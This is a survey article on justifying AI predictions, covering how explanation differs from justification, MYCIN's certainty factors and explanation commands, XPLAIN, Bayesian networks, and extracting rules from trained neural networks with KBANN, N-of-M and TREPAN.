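# Justifying AI predictions by combining symbolic reasoning with numerical models

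## What it takes to justify a prediction

A numerical model, such as a neural network, computes a prediction from an input, using numbers that a training program has tuned to past data. Symbolic reasoning derives conclusions from explicit statements using stated rules, so a person can inspect each step. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to combine the two in systems that predict as well as the numerical model and also give reasons people can check. The people who want those reasons include loan applicants, patients, judges, and staff who must decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation.

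### One refused loan

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, use an imaginary loan application to show how many ways there are to account for the same decision. Suppose the bank scores applications with a neural network. The applicant earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has two recent defaults on her record. The network computes the probability that she will fail to repay, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds a threshold, the bank refuses the loan. The network and the threshold together form a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "grant" and "refuse".

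Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. A weight is a number that sets how strongly an input counts, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit past cases. A person can read the weights in a very small model. Tajouri and colleagues give an example with three weights: −0.2 for income, −0.3 for credit history and +0.5 for recent defaults, so more defaults raise the risk score and more income lowers it. A neural network may have millions of weights in successive layers, and usually no single weight represents income or defaults.

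The network's output for this applicant is 0.8. If the threshold is 0.6, a figure from one of the paper's sample rules, her loan application exceeds it, but so far she has only a score.

An explanation is an account of how or why a system produced an output. One common kind comes from SHAP, a method that borrows the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from a base value, the model's average output over a set of applications, and gives each feature of the case a share of the difference between that average and the actual output. A feature's share is the average change in the output when its value becomes known, taken over the different orders in which the values could come in. For the loan:

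0.4 (base) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The applicant now knows that her defaults hurt her application most and that her job helped a little. She could accept every figure in the sum and still dispute the refusal, because she does not know why two defaults should count against anyone or why the bank set its threshold at 0.6.

A justification is a set of reasons offered to show that an output is right or warranted, whether or not the system used them. In Tajouri and colleagues' example, the bank cites a credit policy meant to protect applicants from risks they cannot bear, says that its income threshold is based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and offers a second review to applicants close to the threshold. The applicant can weigh these reasons, though she may still dislike the outcome.

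A justification in symbolic form needs a rule, a statement that if certain conditions hold then a conclusion holds. It also needs inference, the step from accepted statements to a new one. A proof is a sequence of statements in which each is either given or follows from earlier ones by such a step. Adapted from one of the paper's sample rules, a proof of the refusal takes four lines:

1. The applicant's monthly income is below 1,000 euros (given).
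2. She has more than one recent default (given).
3. If an applicant's income is below 1,000 euros and she has more than one recent default, the bank refuses the loan (rule).
4. The bank refuses the loan (from 1, 2 and 3).

Line 3 helps to justify the refusal if it states bank policy. If it instead describes the network, claiming that inputs of this kind always push the score over 0.6, it is part of an explanation, and someone would have to show that the network really behaves that way. People easily confuse the two, partly because the wording is the same in both cases.

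### Reasons that leave out the computation

Later surveys took much of their vocabulary from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017). In the wording that *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes from them, a system is interpretable if a person can understand its operations. Following them, Miller defines interpretability in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and he treats explanation as one way to gain that understanding. A justification, on this account, shows why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. William Swartout had distinguished explaining from justifying decades earlier, for programs that used hand-written rules.

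A justification can therefore be good even if it leaves out the computation. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) reports that Biran and Cotton themselves concluded that a system can provide justifications without making its internal procedures clear to the user. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian. Pointing out that stopping was lawful and safe is enough to justify the action, without explaining how the car turned camera images into a command to the brakes.

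The gap between explaining a prediction and justifying it hardly mattered for older, rule-based systems. Biran and McKeown's *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (2017) points out that users could often follow the chain of rules behind a conclusion and judge for themselves whether it held. With learned models, even an expert in lending or medicine cannot judge a prediction by looking at the arithmetic.

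People disagree about how far a justification may depart from the computation behind a prediction. In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue that how an algorithm reached a decision can differ from the considerations that make the decision correct, and that the people affected gain more from knowing the considerations. They think this is true whether someone wants to challenge a decision or avoid a bad outcome. They have a point in the loan case, because an applicant can dispute a policy on defaults much more easily than a matrix of weights.

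However, the bank chooses which reasons to give. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it hires locally to support the local economy, which sounds responsible but may hide a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants. Zhou and Joachims (2023) study a similar conflict of interest, in which a group makes decisions with the help of a model that predicts reoffending. The same group must account for those decisions, so it has a motive to defend whatever it decided. They reserve the word "justification" for this kind of self-interested account, as distinct from a good-faith description of the decision system. The bank could likewise defend either decision on the loan, citing the two defaults for a refusal or the stable job for an approval. Biran and Cotton's sense of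 "justification" therefore works as a definition, but it is too permissive to test whether anyone should accept the reasons given.

Some writers use "justification" more broadly. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) applies it to the use of a model on everyone the model might affect. The paper places the burden of showing that the model is reliable on developers and authorities, because ordinary applicants lack the statistical training to assess it. A bank does owe someone that evidence, but an applicant cannot tell from a low overall error rate whether her own refusal is an error. Symbolic methods try to supply reasons for the individual case.

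### Four questions about the reasons

There is no agreed list of tests for such reasons, and even the terms vary from author to author. A workable division, though not a standard one in the field, asks four things:

- Validity: does the conclusion follow from the stated reasons?
- Grounding: do the symbols in the reasons mean what they say, and are they true of the case at hand?
- Faithfulness: did the system decide by these reasons?
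- Usability: can the person who receives the reasons understand them, check them and act on them?

The four requirements are separate, because a justification can meet any three and fail the fourth. Small changes to the loan case show this.

Suppose first that the applicant has one recent default instead of two, and that her low income alone pushes the score over the threshold. The bank writes that it refused her under its policy because she earns only 900 euros. The refusal does not follow from the policy, which requires both low income and more than one default, even though the figure is correct, it decided the outcome, and she can check it and look for better-paid work. This kind of failure is the easiest to catch by machine, because a program that checks proofs would reject the step.

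Suppose instead that the second default is in the record but belongs to another person with the same name. The four-line proof is valid, the network did rely on the entry, and the applicant can read and contest the reason, but the reason is false. A subtler error is a misleading label in a record that is otherwise correct. If the field called "recent defaults" also counts bills paid a day late, the symbol does not mean what the applicant, or the author of the rule, takes it to mean. Checking the logic more carefully will not help in either case, because the mistake is in how the symbol corresponds to the facts.

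Faithfulness fails if the network also receives the applicant's postcode and its score depends on that instead. The bank still states her income and defaults correctly, the policy covers them, and she understands the letter. But deleting both defaults would leave the score at 0.8, while a different postcode would lower it to 0.3. The reasons in the letter had no influence on the refusal, so she might spend a year repairing her credit record and be refused again.

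Researchers in language processing have studied this failure the most. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. If a second program learns to write explanations by imitating human ones, its explanations will tend to be plausible but may not be faithful. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending alongside an explanation and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

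Correct reasons can mislead in the same way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition by Camburu under which faithfulness does not depend on whether the argument is the right one for the task, because a model can reach the right answer by another route. Faithfulness is also difficult to measure. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), those proxies can give different results across tasks and models, so validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

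The last failure is almost the reverse, a justification that is correct and complete but worthless to the loan applicant. The bank could send the applicant the network's entire calculation, with every weight and every sum leading to 0.8, together with its policy of refusing scores over 0.6. The conclusion follows, the numbers are right, and this is exactly how the system decided. *Explain To Decide* describes a complete explanation of a deep neural network as one that reveals all the internal parameters and the mathematics, which is what the bank would be sending.

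A loan applicant can use a much shorter explanation. One message in Tajouri and colleagues' paper tells an applicant to raise her monthly income by 100 euros to get the loan. Biran and McKeown instead wrote a program that turns the numbers into a short text about the evidence. For each feature, it compares the effect on this prediction with the feature's usual effect on predictions of the same class. If a feature normally counts heavily towards a refusal but hardly counted this time, the text lists it as missing evidence, which may give a loan officer cause to doubt the result. In an experiment, the texts significantly helped people judge whether predictions were accurate. The method works directly only on models that add up weighted features. A neural network must first be approximated by a simpler model that behaves similarly around the case, which again raises the question of whether the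 explanation is faithful to the network.

Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that to decide whether and how to contest a decision, people need to know how the system works, what purpose it serves, and which norms and values underlie it. SHAP values, however accurate, contain no information about purpose, norms or values.

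### Where the symbols go

Unlike hand-written rules, neural networks learn from raw data such as scanned payslips or photographs, but nobody can tell from a network's weights why it made a prediction.

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) distinguishes systems that are opaque, systems that can be analyzed mathematically, and systems that emit symbols along with their output, which users can piece together into an explanation. It reserves the term "truly explainable" for systems in which automated reasoning produces the finished explanation, without a person having to complete it. Attempts to meet this standard by combining symbolic reasoning with numerical models differ mainly in where they put the symbols, and most use one of three arrangements.

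One approach is to fit symbols to a finished model from outside. An engineer feeds the bank's network many applications, records its answers, and trains a set of rules or a decision tree to give the same answers. This could produce the rule about low income and more than one default. The rule is short enough for a loan officer to apply by hand, but it describes the network only to the extent that it matches the network's answers. A rule set that matches 95 answers in 100 may still differ from the network on the applicant the officer is assessing.

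Another approach is to compute reasons from the model itself with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetical constraints can all be satisfied at once. The engineer writes the network's arithmetic as constraints, fixes the income at 900 euros and the defaults at two, and checks whether any values of the remaining features would bring the score down to 0.6 or below. If the solver proves that none would, those two facts are sufficient for the refusal. This proof applies to the actual network rather than to an imitation of it, but it doesn't establish whether the network ought to treat people that way. The computation also becomes harder as networks grow.

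In the third arrangement, a logic program makes the decision and the network only supplies its inputs. The network reads the applicant's payslips and bank statements and outputs statements such as "income below 1,000 euros" and "two recent defaults", perhaps each with a probability. The logic program applies the bank's policy to these statements, so the refusal letter gives the rule that actually produced the refusal. But if the network wrongly reports a default, the error carries through the logic into the letter.

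## Expert systems that cited weighted rules, 1975 to 1995

The first programs to combine rules with numbers used no neural networks. People supplied the rules and most of the numbers. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists in a field. One of the earliest, MYCIN, helped physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s, and it grew to about 500 rules. Physicians could ask MYCIN for the rules behind its advice, and much of the later research on explanation began as an attempt to fix flaws in these explanations.

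### How MYCIN weighed evidence

According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in the project's own book, the specialists who supplied the rules used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". They seldom claimed that a finding proved anything. The team therefore attached a number called a certainty factor to statements and rules. According to van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, the scale for a statement runs from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and 0 means the evidence favors neither.

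A certainty factor is not a probability. In one consultation, MYCIN assigned the same organism certainty factors of 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*. An organism cannot be both, so if these were probabilities, they could not add up to more than 1.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print a rule that shows the arithmetic. Rule 037 has four premises:

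1. The organism is gram-negative (a result from a staining test that sorts bacteria into two groups).
2. It is rod-shaped.
3. It is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
4. The patient did not acquire the infection in hospital.

If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. Suppose that premises 1, 2 and 4 are certain and that premise 3 has a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among the premises and multiplies it by the rule's factor:

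0.8 (weakest premise) × 0.8 (rule) = 0.64

Often a second rule supports the same conclusion. If the first result is X and the second is Y, and both are positive, the combined certainty is X + Y(1 − X). With an invented second rule that gives 0.5:

0.64 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.82

The first result left a gap between 0.64 and full certainty, and the second closes half of it. The total can approach 1 but never pass it, and it doesn't depend on the order of the rules.

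Evidence against a conclusion caused more trouble. MYCIN at first totalled the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules could push the total in favour to 0.999, but a single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 that a statement had to exceed before most rules would use it. From about 1977, the program instead added the positive and negative values and divided the sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value, which gives more than 0.99 in the same case.

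### The WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked the rules' premises one by one. If a premise needed a missing fact, finding that fact became a subgoal with its own rules. If those rules could not supply the fact, the program prompted the physician for it.

As the program worked, it stored each goal in a record called the history tree. Each entry showed whether the program had pursued the goal by asking a question or by applying rules, which rules had succeeded, and why the others had failed. Each subgoal was stored below the rule that needed it. Two commands let the physician move around this tree during a consultation.

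In Scott and colleagues' example, MYCIN asks whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN moves up one level and prints its goal of determining the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037, listing the three premises it has already established separately from the one still open. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up to Rule 003, which uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

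HOW moves down the tree. When the physician asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program cites Rule 027, which gave the 0.8 for facultative used in the calculation above and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). For the gram stain, the program answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered earlier.

Physicians could also ask about conclusions that MYCIN had not drawn. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN cited Rule 033, which could have reached that conclusion but required the organism to be round. When asked how it had identified an organism as *E. coli*, it listed three rules with the running certainty after each, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. By the combining formula, the second rule contributed only about 0.15 and the third about 0.42, so a doubtful physician should check the third rule first.

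The commands grew out of a debugging tool. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the project's book, recounts that Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule as program code. His colleagues saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question. The team wrote all the rules from about 60 basic building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule automatically.

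MYCIN's answers therefore score well on faithfulness. Their text came from the same rules that produced the conclusion, so there was no separate account that could become inconsistent with those rules. The answers score less well on grounding. For example, one question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer depended on the physician and the rule's author meaning the same thing by the word. Authors could add a clarification to a question, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that this might not remove the ambiguity.

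### Does 0.82 follow from the rules?

Anyone who accepts the first three lines of the loan refusal proof must accept the fourth. It is less clear what follows from accepting MYCIN's rules, because the result depends on how the author wrote them. Suppose findings A, B and C are all present, and each supports conclusion D with a factor of 0.5. Three separate rules give D a certainty of 0.875, but a single rule with the premise "A or B or C" gives 0.5, even though the two versions are equivalent in ordinary logic. Entering Rule 037 twice under different rule numbers would similarly raise the certainty in the example from 0.64 to 0.87 without any new fact about the patient.

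Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, worked out what has to be true of the evidence for the combining formula to make sense. MYCIN's designers had originally defined a positive certainty factor as the rise in a hypothesis's probability divided by the largest rise possible. A negative factor was the fall divided by the largest fall possible. Heckerman shows that these definitions make the result depend on the order of the evidence. Take a hypothesis with a probability of 0.4, one finding with a factor of 0.7 and another with −0.5:

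- With the supporting finding first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41.
- With the opposing finding first, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

MYCIN's combining formula gives the same answer whatever order the evidence is combined in, so it cannot be computing what the definitions describe. Heckerman started instead from the properties the designers wanted, such as independence from order, and looked for probabilistic quantities that have them. He found infinitely many, including one that reproduces MYCIN's combining formula exactly. All of them require the pieces of evidence to be conditionally independent, meaning that once it is known whether the hypothesis is true, one finding carries no information about the other.

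Medical findings often violate this assumption. If the invented second rule relied on another reading of the same stained slide, a fault in the slide could affect both rules, and 0.82 would be too high. Heckerman adds that the assumption generally fails when there are more than two hypotheses and exactly one must be true, as in MYCIN's main task of identifying an organism. Taking the lowest certainty among a rule's premises also violates the assumption, and he found no probabilistic interpretation for the way MYCIN multiplied certainties along a chain of rules.

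He concluded that probability theory could do what certainty factors had been invented to do. The MYCIN team had seen many of the same problems. In 1976 Shortliffe wrote a memo with five alternative schemes, but the team adopted none of them, mainly because the program's decisions were good and partly for lack of time.

An experiment in 1979 suggests why MYCIN's treatment recommendations were good in spite of the theory. William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the rules' certainty factors to increasingly coarse scales. With only 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 available, the list of organisms changed in five cases and the recommended treatment in one. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. The chapter's explanation is that one drug often works against many organisms, so a wrong list can still lead to the right prescription.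 This is reassuring about the treatments MYCIN recommended, but it gives a physician no grounds for trusting the difference between 0.74 for one organism and 0.7 for another.

The factors also had no single agreed meaning. Some came from published statistics, but most combined likelihood with the harm a mistake would do. For example, a rule about burn patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* because this bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A physician who took that factor as a measure of how likely *Pseudomonas* was would have misread it.

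### The medicine that the rules left out

Clancey built GUIDON to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, but found that the rules were poor teaching material. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1982) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule doesn't mention this. MYCIN could cite the rule to a student but couldn't explain what was wrong with tetracycline, and better arithmetic would not have helped.

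Knowing the reason for a rule matters outside the classroom too. Clancey observes that experts can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about its justification. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell when to make an exception. For example, a physician who knows that tetracycline is withheld from children because it can damage their teeth might still give it to a child whom no other available drug would save.

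Clancey sorts the missing material into three kinds. Support knowledge is the reason a rule holds. The support for rule 543, which links steroid treatment to certain bacteria in meningitis, is that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. Structural knowledge organises the subject, for example by dividing the causes of meningitis into common and unusual ones. Strategic knowledge governs the order of the investigation. Rule writers had built some of their strategy into the order of a rule's premises without recording why. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which had no medical basis.

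Some premises served a purpose that the printed rule did not show. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and included the age condition so that the program could skip the question about alcoholism for them. In print, the age condition looks like a second medical reason. An explanation that repeats the rule word for word therefore describes the program accurately but gives a false impression of the medicine.

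Clancey's remedy was to write down the missing knowledge. He describes a small program that linked the findings in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection, such as how the organism enters the body and reaches the site. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that organisms from the throat can get into an alcoholic's lungs and that the patient has weakened defences. NEOMYCIN, a larger successor to MYCIN, included a classification of diseases, causal knowledge and explicit strategies. According to *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004), it aimed to explain the strategy as well as the chain of rules.

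A justification of this kind has no natural stopping point. The account of tetracycline, for example, could go on to explain how the drug binds chemically to bone. Clancey proposes stopping at an idea the learner already accepts, such as that nobody wants black teeth. A justification that stops there can be usable without being true. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to a bacterial infection. Biologists had since discredited the explanation, but it remained a good way to remember the rule.

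### A program that kept its own derivation

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the patient takes too much. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor could produce English explanations from its own code and from a trace, or record, of the steps it had carried out. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) gives an example in which a user asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level. Its answer listed the top goal of beginning therapy, the step of checking sensitivities, and the current step of checking sensitivity due to calcium.

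All of this was correct, but it did not tell a physician what calcium has to do with digitalis. Other answers described the program's bookkeeping, such as adding a condition to a list of "reasons of reduction", as if it were medical reasoning. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows wanted to know, for example, why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The programmer had needed such answers to write the code, but the code ran without them. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

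His solution was XPLAIN, a system in which a program wrote the advisor and recorded how it did so. The program drew on a domain model, which contained causal facts, and on domain principles, which were general methods. One causal fact was that low potassium in the blood makes parts of the heart more likely to take over its pacing, which can lead to a dangerous irregular rhythm. Another was that too much digitalis has the same effect. One of the principles was to lower the dose of a drug when the patient has a finding that causes the same danger as an overdose.

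The program then worked as follows:

1. It started from the goal of administering digitalis and broke it into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
2. It searched the domain model for findings that fitted the principle, and found low potassium and high calcium.
3. It filled in the principle once for each finding, which produced steps to check the level and reduce the dose if necessary.
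4. It went on breaking goals down until only basic operations such as arithmetic remained, and stored the whole tree of goals.

When a user asks why the finished advisor asks for the potassium level, XPLAIN finds that step in the tree and the principle used to add it. In Swartout's sample answer, XPLAIN explains that the advisor is anticipating toxicity. Low potassium can lead to the dangerous rhythm, and digitalis has the same effect, so the advisor reduces the dose. If the user then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that mentions the similarity to potassium.

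This explains more than a trace does and is still faithful, because the code was derived from the same reasons that the answer gives. But those reasons are only as good as the causal model. If its claim about potassium were wrong, XPLAIN would write a faulty advisor and fluently justify it with the same error. The paper demonstrates the system with sample dialogues and reports no trial with physicians. It also does not address confusion about terms, which arose in the 1979 trials when a user could not tell whether "stable" kidney function meant that it was normal or that it was abnormal but steady.

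Other researchers accepted less faithful explanations to make them clearer. Lacave and Díez describe work by Michael Wick and colleagues, who treated solving a problem and explaining the solution as separate tasks. People who explain a solution leave out many of the steps they took and may add arguments they didn't use to find it. Wick's prototype, REX, took clues from an expert system's reasoning and built a new line of explanation from them. This explanation may be easier to follow than a long chain of rules, which Lacave and Díez list among MYCIN's weaknesses, but the user has to trust that it supports the same conclusion for good reasons.

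### What Bayesian networks did to explanation

Heckerman's criticism suggested a return to probability theory, and in the late 1980s Bayesian networks made this practical. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, often drawn from causes to effects. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Because the diagram shows which findings depend on one another, the program can allow for the overlap between two readings of the same slide. Bayesian networks replaced certainty factors in much of the research on medical diagnosis.

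Bayesian networks improved the numbers but made the reasoning harder to show. A single observation can change the probability of many variables at once, in both directions along the network's arrows, so there is no list of applied rules for a WHY command to display. Designers therefore had to compute explanations separately. One kind of explanation, which Lacave and Díez trace to Judea Pearl's 1988 work, is the most probable assignment of values to a set of variables, such as the combination of diseases that best accounts for the symptoms.

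Another kind of explanation lists how much each finding counts. Heckerman recommends measuring this by the weight of evidence, the logarithm of how many times more likely the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A symptom four times as common among people with a disease as among people without it has a weight of about 1.4. The weights of conditionally independent findings add up. A program for diagnosing dyspepsia in Glasgow displayed these weights to explain its conclusions. Such a list, like the SHAP values for the loan, doesn't explain why a finding should count.

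The causal arrows can provide part of that reason, and Lacave and Díez note that people find causal models easier to understand. But in 2004 they judged that most expert systems at the time gave worse explanations than MYCIN had.

### Twenty auditors

Throughout this period, designers argued that users would not accept advice without an explanation. In a survey by the MYCIN group, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a consultation program. The survey measured preferences, and there was little evidence on whether explanations changed anyone's mind.

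Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested this in a laboratory with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the output of a simulated auditing expert system. The system offered three types of explanation that match the earlier debates: a trace of the reasoning, a justification, and an account of the overall strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justification changed their attitudes towards the system the most. This is consistent with Clancey and Swartout's view that people want to know why a step is reasonable, though the sample was small and came from one profession.

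The experiment measured changes in belief, so an auditor persuaded of a false conclusion by a well-written justification would have counted in the explanation's favour. To find out whether justifications help people judge correctly, researchers would have to include wrong conclusions and count how often the auditors rejected them, as some later experiments on users did. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to fields where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify, but persuasive errors are also hardest to catch in those fields.

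## Rules and background knowledge fitted to trained models from outside, from 1990

An expert system could cite the rules people had written for it, but a trained neural network has only weights. From about 1990, researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks.

### Rules that passed through a network

In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik made it easier to extract rules from a trained network by inserting rules before training. Their method then trains the network on examples and extracts a corrected set of rules.

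A program called KBANN inserts the rules into the network. It creates a unit for each condition and each conclusion in the rules. Where a conclusion depends on a condition, it adds a link with a large weight, and it sets each unit's threshold so that the untrained network gives the same answers as the rules. It also adds links with small weights from inputs that the rules don't use, so that training can strengthen these links if the inputs prove useful.

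The test problems came from molecular biology. One was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where an enzyme attaches to start expressing a gene. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the superfluous stretches that a cell removes when it makes a protein. Rules from the biological literature gave the right answer on 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. Towell and Shavlik (1993) explain in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that the promoter rules reached 50% only because they rejected all 106 examples, half of which were not promoters.

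After training, the extraction program works through the network one unit at a time. In the published example, a unit Z has seven inputs, A to G, each either on or off, and Z switches on if the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 10.9. Three of the weights are close to 6 and four are close to 1. The program groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, which gives 6.1 for A, C and F and 1.1 for the other four. It then checks whether the small weights can ever change the result:

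- One large weight plus all four small ones: 6.1 + (4 × 1.1) = 10.5, so Z stays off.
- Two large weights alone: 2 × 6.1 = 12.2, so Z switches on.

The small weights never matter, so the program deletes them and writes "if 2 of {A, C, F} then Z". The method is called N-of-M because its rules require N conditions out of a list of M. In real networks the groups seldom separate this clearly. When they don't, the program also deletes any group that isn't needed for any training example, and retrains the thresholds while holding the weights fixed. Both steps can make the rules differ from the network on new cases.

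An older approach searched for every combination of inputs that was enough to switch a unit on. For Z, it would find three rules, one for each pair of large weights. On the promoter network, Towell and Shavlik's version of this search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, too many for anyone to understand.

The N-of-M rules were about as accurate as the networks on examples held back from training. On promoters, Towell and Shavlik found no statistically significant difference. On splice junctions, the rules made fewer errors than the network, but the difference was again not significant. This is probably because training had fitted some of the small weights to chance features of the training examples, and extraction deleted those weights. On promoters, the rules were also significantly more accurate than those from EITHER, a program that edits rules directly without using a network.

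Some of the changes had a biological meaning. The original rules required a match in two regions of the DNA and set a condition on the twist of the helix. The trained network did not use the twist, and the rules extracted from it omitted that condition. EITHER also dropped it, so Towell and Shavlik took the change as evidence about promoters and not just about their network.

The rules are harder to read than the Z example suggests. One requires two out of three named DNA bases and forbids certain other bases at the same three positions. Several others still contain numerical weights, so a biologist must count the matches in each of several patterns, multiply each count by a number such as 3.8 or −3.0, and check whether the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network's 3,000 links.

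Grounding is also a problem, because the extracted rules reuse the original names, which are accurate only if each unit still stands for the same thing after training. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable. But if the original vocabulary lacks a term that the network needs, training tends to change the meaning of an existing unit to supply it. The rule then uses a familiar name for something else, like the bank's "recent defaults" field that also counts bills paid a day late.

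Bad starting rules can do more harm than a misleading label. Towell and Shavlik corrupted the rules for two artificial problems with known solutions before inserting them into a network. In the first problem, the method recovered the correct rules from 4 of 5 corrupted versions. In the second, 7 of 15 corrupted versions left the network unable to learn even its training examples, although an ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the problem.

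### Asking the network instead of opening it

N-of-M extraction needs a network built from rules. Craven and Shavlik removed that requirement in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Their program, TREPAN, runs inputs through the network, records the outputs, and grows a decision tree that matches them as closely as possible. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a class, such as "grant" or "refuse". The tree serves as a surrogate, a simpler model that people read in place of the original. Because TREPAN never examines the network's weights, it could also imitate any other classifier.

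The program proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true classes with the network's answers. The tree will therefore learn what the network does, including its mistakes.
2. It picks the point in the tree where growth could help most. For each open node n it computes reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network.
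3. It makes up extra cases for that node, drawing the value of each feature at random from its distribution in the training data while respecting the tests higher up the tree. The network classifies these too. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test.
4. It finds the best single test for separating the classes, then tries adding conditions to turn it into an N-of-M test, such as "at least 2 of: income below 1,000 euros, more than one default, less than a year in the job".
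5. It closes a node once it is confident that nearly all cases there belong to one class, and it stops altogether when the tree reaches a set size, 15 tests in the experiments.

Suppose 40% of cases reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network 90% of the time, and 10% reach another, where it agrees 50% of the time. Their scores under the formula are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first, even though fewer cases reach it.

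Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN can make up as many as it needs, and this may be why its trees did better. Craven and Shavlik compared them with trees from C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data:

| Dataset | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
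| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, and significantly so on all but the promoter dataset. They were also small, averaging 9 to 12 tests, whereas C4.5 used 155 for protein-coding DNA.

### The cases where the surrogate is wrong

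A fidelity of 85.7% means that the tree's answer differs from the network's on one example in seven. If a bank used such a tree to explain its network's loan decisions, a loan officer who read only the tree would give one applicant in seven reasons for a decision the bank had not made. The officer can catch these cases by running both models and comparing the answers, but those applicants would then have no explanation.

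The disagreements may also mostly affect the people who most need an explanation. Towell and Shavlik's rules gave the same answer as the network on 93% of the splice-junction training examples and 99% of the promoter ones. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 31% and 10% of the time, respectively. These low figures rest on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples.

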